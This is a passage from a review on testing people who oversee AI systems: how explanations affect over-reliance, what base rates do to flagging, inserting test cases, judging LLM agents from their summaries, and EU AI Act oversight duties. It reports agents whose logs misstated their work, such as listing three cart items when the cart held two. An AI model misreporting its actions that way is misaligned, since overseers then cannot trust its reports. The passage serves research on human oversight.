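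The account does not fit the cases where explanations did harm. It implies that an explanation that fails to make checking easier should leave people no worse off than having none. But the deceptive explanations in Danry and colleagues' experiment misled people more than wrong verdicts given without explanations, and seeing agreeing verdicts made Mishra and colleagues' participants miss more errors. Perhaps people do check, but check the wrong thing. They can quickly see whether three photographs match the species the AI named, but a match does not show that the AI named the right species. This problem could not arise in the maze experiments, because a path that crosses a wall is visibly impossible. Those experiments were a best case, since the explanation always exposed the error.

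Another risk is explaining every disappointing result afterwards by saying that checking must have taken too much effort. Medium mazes show the risk, since Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted a benefit there and did not find one. A fair test of the account would measure the effort first. A pilot group could judge the robot's routes with and without explanations while the tester records how long people need to reach the right verdict. The tester could then predict which items explanations will help with before running the main experiment. It would help to use small and large maps, and to compare explanations whose figures people can check on the map with explanations they have to take on faith.

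### From advice to a system's own actions

Most of this evidence is about advice on a decision that participants had to make themselves, as in the experiments by Mishra, van der Waa, Spillner, Morrison, Vasconcelos and Le and their colleagues. Danry and colleagues studied what people believe about statements. Only Zhang and colleagues and Sukkerd and colleagues studied explanations of what an agent itself did or planned, and Zhang and colleagues did not ask whether the agent had acted well.

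In early trials of their experiment, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true, and found that many read the evidence and ignored the AI. They then changed the question to whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, which made people evaluate the AI. The new question is close to asking whether a system decided well.

People probably misread explanations in the same ways when a system decides as when it only advises, because skipping a text, missing an invented fact and mistaking coherence for truth do not depend on who makes the decision. The size of the effects may differ, however. Someone who gets advice on a car has to give an answer, whereas the recipient of a robot's decision can let the route stand by doing nothing, which may make her more accepting. But she also knows her own priorities better than the robot does, while van der Waa and colleagues' volunteers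 knew less about insulin than the system was supposed to know, so she may be better able to spot a decision that doesn't suit her. Because these differences could have opposite effects on acceptance, a tester should treat the advice studies as a source of hypotheses and measure acceptance rates for the system in question.

### Remedies and what they cost

**Asking for a verdict first.** People who must give their own answer before seeing the AI's are less likely to adopt its mistakes. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on this and similar methods, such as making people wait for the AI's answer. The methods reduced reliance on both wrong and correct advice, as general wariness would. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who judged an X-ray before seeing the AI's reading relied less on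 its advice, even though the AI was more accurate than they were.

The tester could ask the recipient which route she would take before revealing the delivery robot's choice, but this adds time to every delivery. It also offers little protection when she and the robot make the same mistake. Spillner and colleagues found that people hurry past advice that agrees with them.

Le and colleagues asked 302 people whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The AI assisting them was wrong about six of the 12 houses. One group saw the AI's recommended price and the evidence for and against it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three prices, without a recommendation.

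| | Recommendation with its evidence | Evidence on every option |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 82.2% | 75.6% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 73.9% | 53.3% |
| Average time | 17.9 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

Agreement fell in both rows but much more when the AI was wrong, so people became better at avoiding its errors but somewhat less likely to reach its correct answers. Whether this is a net improvement depends on how often the AI is wrong. If 10% of its answers are wrong, the second design prevents about two wrong agreements in every 100 cases and causes about six wrong disagreements. The two numbers are equal when about 24% of its answers are wrong. Below that rate, the design is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a correct one. At a 10% error rate, it would have to do about three times as much harm.

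People in the second group never saw the recommendation and could agree with it only by reaching the same answer, so "over-reliance" is a slightly odd name for what the experiment measured. Evidence can also mislead people. For one house, all the evidence pointed to a medium price when the true price was high, and in a follow-up experiment everyone who saw the evidence on every option chose medium.

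A third group saw only the evidence for the AI's answer, without being told which answer it supported. They agreed with wrong answers about as rarely as the people who saw the evidence on every option (54.2%), but they disagreed with 41.3% of the right ones. Withholding the recommendation is therefore not enough unless people also compare the options.

Showing the alternatives a system rejected is the remedy with the best direct evidence for a system's own decisions. It helped Sukkerd and colleagues' participants judge both good and bad plans more accurately. Van der Waa and colleagues' explanations also contrasted the advice with another option, but they made people more likely to follow the advice without making them significantly more accurate. The difference may lie in what people learned about the alternative. In Sukkerd and colleagues' study, the robot's explanations gave the number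 of minutes and collisions the other route would involve, which participants could compare with their own priorities, whereas van der Waa and colleagues' insulin system gave only the conditions under which it would have advised something else. The remedy also fails if the list leaves out the option the recipient would have preferred.

**Stating uncertainty.** Participants in Warren and colleagues' study used the AI's verdict more often when it reported high certainty. But the researchers had chosen the claims so that the AI was wrong just as often when it was certain as when it was not, so participants could not use the certainty number to judge whether the AI was right. Explaining the reasons for the uncertainty did not reduce their use of wrong verdicts.

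Stated uncertainty can help only if it is higher when the system is more likely to be wrong. Mishra and colleagues cite several studies in which people judged advice better after learning how likely it was to be correct. A designer can check this before involving any participants, by comparing the robot's stated confidence with its record on decisions whose quality is known. The check should include the faults that the test is about, because a robot with an outdated map will state just as much confidence in its figures as one with a current map.

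The blue path in Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes made errors conspicuous and worked better than anything else they tried, but a robot that could detect that its route was impossible would not take it. This approach is more practical when a second system checks the route, for example by comparing the robot's map with a recent photograph of the corridor and marking any differences in the explanation.

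All these remedies risk causing under-trust, and so do poor explanations. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that unfaithful or overly complex explanations can lead people to question outputs that would have helped them. Consistent with this, Morrison and colleagues found that people were less likely to switch to the AI's right answer when its explanation was wrong. A recipient who reads a garbled account of a sensible detour may send the robot back through the crowded corridor. Tests of over-trust tend to miss this because they focus on bad decisions with convincing explanations. Including some good decisions with clumsy or partly wrong explanations would show how much useful work people reject because the system explained it badly.

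## Testing people who oversee deployed systems

A test of an operator who watches a dozen delivery robots has to allow for the ways her job differs from a typical experiment. She reads explanations all day, and almost all the routes she sees are good, whereas experiments usually include many bad decisions. Experimenters also usually decide the right answer beforehand, but at work, colleagues may disagree about whether a route was bad, or find out weeks later that the robot's map was out of date. Her training and her knowledge of how the robots usually behave should help her notice an odd route, but may also make her complacent. She may have only seconds for each decision, while participants in an experiment often have minutes.

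### When bad decisions are rare

Suppose an overseer catches 75% of bad decisions and wrongly flags 11% of good ones, roughly the rates for people who read explanations in Sukkerd and colleagues' delivery-robot experiment. The table applies these rates to 1,000 decisions.

| | 500 bad decisions | 20 bad decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad decisions caught | 375 | 15 |
| Bad decisions missed | 125 | 5 |
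| Good decisions flagged | 55 | 108 |
| Share of flags that are right | 87% | 12% |

The overseer distinguishes good decisions from bad ones equally well in both columns. But when good decisions outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1, even a low false-alarm rate produces far more wrong flags than right ones.

The overseer raises about 123 flags, although only 20 decisions are bad, so a manager who expects 20 flags will hire too few people. If each flag takes ten minutes to check, checking them all takes more than 20 hours, or 82 minutes for every bad decision found. A second overseer with the same error rates could review the flags first. If her mistakes were unrelated to the first overseer's, she would pass on about 11 bad decisions and 12 good ones, so nearly half of the remaining flags would be right. But the two overseers together would miss about nine bad decisions, compared with five for the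 first overseer alone.

The overseer could also change how readily she flags a decision. In the next table, only her threshold changes, and her sensitivity stays the same (a d′ of 1.9).

| Threshold | Bad decisions caught, of 20 | Good decisions flagged, of 980 | Share of flags that are right | Best if a miss is this many times as costly as a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags readily | 19 | 391 | 5% | 183 |
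| As in the example | 15 | 108 | 12% | 29 |
| Flags reluctantly | 9 | 20 | 31% | 6 |

If a robot's bad decision might delay a parcel by five minutes, the overseer should probably flag only the decisions she strongly suspects are bad. If a bad route could injure somebody, 391 false alarms may be acceptable. The person responsible for the consequences should choose the threshold for flagging, and the overseer should know what it is. Otherwise she may start flagging less because most of her flags turn out to be wrong.

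The 75% may not hold in real work either. In their framework for human oversight, *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. An overseer who has approved 200 good routes in a row may read the next explanation less carefully than a participant who has just seen three bad ones. Finding out requires testing overseers during an ordinary shift.

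### A procedure for periodic testing

1. **Sample past decisions, including ones that nobody flagged.** All the misses are among the unflagged decisions. In the example, 877 unflagged decisions contain five bad ones, so reviewers would have to read about 175 to find one. They can sample high-stakes deliveries more heavily, as long as they correct for this when estimating overall rates.
2. **Have at least two people judge each decision independently under a written standard.** The judges should see what the system could have known, but not the outcome, the overseer's verdict or each other's answers. If they still disagree after discussing a case, the tester should record it as disputed and leave it out of the overseer's score.
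3. **Insert known bad decisions into the overseer's normal work.** The software must prevent a test case from reaching a real robot, whatever the overseer decides, and the tester should suspend testing during a real emergency. Overseers should know that tests happen, but not when. The tester should also insert some good decisions made up in the same way, so that nobody can recognise a bad one by its formatting.
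4. **Repeat the test at intervals.** An extra round makes sense whenever the system, its explanations or the workload changes, because an earlier score may no longer apply.
5. **Report misses by quality attribute and by severity**, alongside the rate of false alarms.

Inserted cases are necessary because natural ones are too few. If an overseer catches 15 of 20 bad decisions, the 95% confidence interval for her true rate runs from 53% to 89%. If she catches 75 of 100, it runs from 66% to 82%. But inserting 100 bad cases in one week would make bad decisions common and might make her more alert. Adding five bad cases to every 1,000 decisions would produce 100 after 20,000 decisions and raise the share of bad ones only from 2% to about 2.5%. A team can reach that total sooner by pooling its results, although one weak overseer may go unnoticed in the pooled figure.

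The next table gives invented results for a team that missed 25 of 100 inserted cases.

| What was wrong with the route | Small mistakes missed | Serious mistakes missed |
|---|---|---|
| Too slow | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Too many expected collisions | 5 of 20 | 1 of 10 |
| Too intrusive | 8 of 15 | 8 of 15 |

The team misses about half of the intrusive routes, and it misses serious cases as often as small ones, so perhaps the screen does not show which rooms are private offices. Someone who saw only the overall miss rate of 25% might conclude instead that everyone needs more training. Changing the screen would be cheaper than retraining the team, and the next round of tests would show whether it had worked.

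### Judging agents built on language models

A software agent built on a language model may take hundreds of steps to plan a trip or compile a report. Few people watch every step, so the person in charge often judges the work from the agent's own summary. The summary is weak evidence of how well the agent did, because it will usually repeat any misinterpretation made during the work, and fluent text can persuade people even when it doesn't inform them.

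In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested whether 248 people could spot an agent's faulty plans. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early model. It wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting an alarm and booking flights, and then carried it out in a simulated environment. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action, some could do both, and some neither. Three of the original plans were correct and three were faulty. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct outcome.

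Depending on the task and the group, 75% to 97% of participants gave the right answer about the correct plans, but only 3% to 27% gave the right answer about the faulty ones. In the two groups that could not edit the plans, people distrusted about 13% of the faulty plans and about the same share of the correct ones, so their d′ was close to zero. Their average score was about 50%, the same as they would have got by trusting every plan.

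The scoring makes these results look somewhat worse than they are, because the question was about the outcome but the researchers scored the answers by the quality of the plan. The plan for paying a credit-card bill was faulty, yet the agent still completed the task correctly 78% of the time without human help, so people had some reason to trust it. Trust was more clearly misplaced in the currency task. Its plan put a purchase and a sale into a single step, so the agent carried out only one of them, and the task failed for everyone who could not edit the plan. Of those people, 80% to 89% had trusted it. All three faulty plans were also for tasks that people in a pilot study had considered riskier, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the fault from that of the task.

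Editing did not make people better judges of the plans. It slightly improved the faulty currency plan but made all three correct plans worse on average. Checking each action helped more in one task, a trip to Japan. The agent had a correct plan for this task but usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. When participants could correct the agent as it worked, the success rate rose from about 5% to about 22%, though most still did not stop the mistake.

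Participants who reported more experience with automated assistants were slightly worse at judging whether the agent had done its tasks correctly (a correlation of −0.20). Familiarity with this kind of tool is therefore a poor substitute for testing an overseer on the system she will supervise.

Current agents would rarely make GPT-3.5's mistakes, but people also miss the mistakes that better agents make. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that uses a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it could not find, and only three of those six participants noticed.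 In a task about ordering food, one participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to the cart when the cart held only two.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. Each type of summary came with different tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so differences in task difficulty could partly explain the ranking. The researchers also realised during the study that "insufficient information" was a valid answer for some tasks.

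For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the full record of the run and compared this new interface with the original. The agent now ran on GPT-5. Twelve new participants judged four results with each interface and had about five minutes per result. Half of the results were wrong.

| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
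| Wrong results accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong result (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Average time when catching a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

The counts follow from the percentages and averages that the researchers report. The new interface saved time but did not help people catch more errors, and it made them more confident in the errors they accepted, possibly because the checklist repeated the agent's own claims. Participants saw a green tick even when the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met. The rise in confidence is uncertain because only 12 people took part.

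A test for people who oversee such agents should give them the same summary and the same amount of time they have at work. It should include runs in which the summary contradicts what the agent did, like the food order run. Comparing overseers who see only the summary with others who also see the cart would show how many errors overseers miss because they see only the summary.

Published collections of agent runs can supply some of the bad cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) draws on a collection of 184 failed runs, each with a human label identifying the decisive mistake. Because all these runs failed, a tester also has to add successful ones. The paper excludes seven records of more than 200,000 characters (roughly 33,000 words) from this collection and a second one because nobody reads that much in one pass. An overseer with other work waiting will not read records of that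 length either.

Testing people who supervise an agent while it works requires more detailed labels. *When to Intervene?* (2026) describes 1,259 runs containing 1,403 errors, with labels for when each error began, when an observer could recognise it and whether the agent recovered on its own. An overseer should not lose points for missing an error before it became visible, or automatically gain points for stopping an agent that was about to correct itself, because interrupting has a downside too.

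### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

In the European Union, some companies will soon have a legal reason to care how well their overseers perform. Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include certain systems used in education and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product. Many software agents will fall outside it. The article requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do several things:

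- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article defines as a possible tendency to rely on the system's output automatically or too much
- interpret the output correctly.

Overseers must also be able to disregard or override the output and stop the system. Article 26(2) separately requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

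Article 14 does not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The technical standards meant to help companies comply are also late. By October 2026, only one had appeared, on quality management.

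### Proving automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will just add a warning to the instructions. They argue that a warning would not be enough because the article requires effective oversight. In their view, signs of automation bias could therefore be evidence that a provider had failed in its duty.

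But one wrong approval is weak evidence of bias, because the overseer may have been tired or may have considered the case carefully and made an honest mistake. Psychologists usually establish bias by comparing many decisions under controlled conditions, and repeating such an experiment for a court case would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on experts who review the overseer's working conditions and records. For example, time stamps might show that an overseer approved each decision after two seconds.

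The problem is harder when nobody can say what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a system that selects job applicants for interview. Its provider treats the selection as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the selection fails the provider's test, but an overseer approves it anyway.

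She may have deferred to the machine, or she may have reasonably judged that the selection was fair, since inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. The provider's threshold does not settle whether it was fair, because EU non-discrimination law has relied less on statistics than on context and judicial intuition. To prove that she relied on the system too much, someone must first show that she should have rejected its output, and the employer, the provider and a court could each apply a different standard.

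Testing in advance avoids part of this difficulty. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that empirically testing an oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", though they doubt that lawmakers will require anything so costly for every high-risk system. A tester can choose cases that are bad under every standard in dispute, like the robot's Route C, which is slower, riskier and more intrusive than Route A. All the overseers would see the same facts about every route, but only some would see which one the robot chose. If those who saw the robot's choice approved Route C 25% of the time and the others picked it 10% of the time, the robot's choice would be influencing people who had enough information to know better. This would be good evidence that the arrangement produces automation bias, but it would not prove that bias caused a particular approval or show whether overseers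 are biased in the disputed cases that are most likely to reach a court.

Article 14 mentions the tendency to rely on a system too much but not the tendency to reject good output. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may therefore design systems that encourage overseers to reject too much, with the consequences falling on the deployer and the people affected by the decisions. Reporting false alarms (good output rejected) as well as misses (bad output accepted) would reveal this.

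### Whether overseers can act on what they notice

A correct verdict prevents no harm if the overseer cannot act on it. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a deliberate activity that includes monitoring a system and intervening when necessary, and they judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Suppose the overseer in the base-rate example recognises 15 of the 20 bad routes but can stop only nine of those robots in time. She would score 75% on a test of her verdicts on the bad routes, but her oversight would prevent only 45% of the bad deliveries.

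Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task. The relevant information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, she must also be able to act, which takes authority, skill, willingness and coordination with colleagues, and a suitable action must be feasible in the time available without unacceptable drawbacks.

A tester can use these requirements to find out why an inserted bad case got through.

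| What happened | Likely remedy |
|---|---|
| The screen did not show that the corridor was clear | Connect the missing data |
| The screen showed it, but the overseer did not look | Change the layout or reduce the workload |
| She saw it but still thought the detour was right | Train her on the owner's priorities |
| She objected but needed a manager's permission | Give her the authority to stop the robot |
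| She pressed stop after the robot had arrived | Delay departure or send the alert earlier |

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe similar conditions and add that overseers need self-control and suitable intentions. An overseer whose job is too dull to hold her attention lacks self-control, even if she has good eyesight and training. If her employer rewards her for clearing the queue quickly, she may lack suitable intentions. Sterz and colleagues also warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that the organisation ignores by default. A tester should therefore follow some inserted cases all the way through, to check that a flag reaches someone who responds and that the stop command works on a robot in a safe test area.

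Some interventions can happen after the fact. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between stopping a single output, correcting the system after looking at many outputs, and enforcing legal or contractual obligations. Different people may do these jobs. An operator who keeps seeing unnecessary detours may be unable to change the robot's map, but she can report the pattern to a developer who can. Results broken down by attribute are useful because the developer needs to know what kind of mistake keeps recurring.

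The framework comes from discussions among researchers and includes a template for documenting who monitors what and who can intervene. Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. These trials show that the template can help people notice gaps on paper, but they did not measure whether oversight improved. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that it is still difficult to test whether oversight meets legal requirements.

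They also accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for some systems, especially groups of interacting agents, and that these systems may need limits built in before deployment. If repeated tests show that overseers cannot stop a robot before it enters a crowded corridor, the owner can block that corridor on the robot's map during busy hours. A software agent might instead have a spending cap that it cannot exceed, regardless of what its summary contains or who approves the spending.
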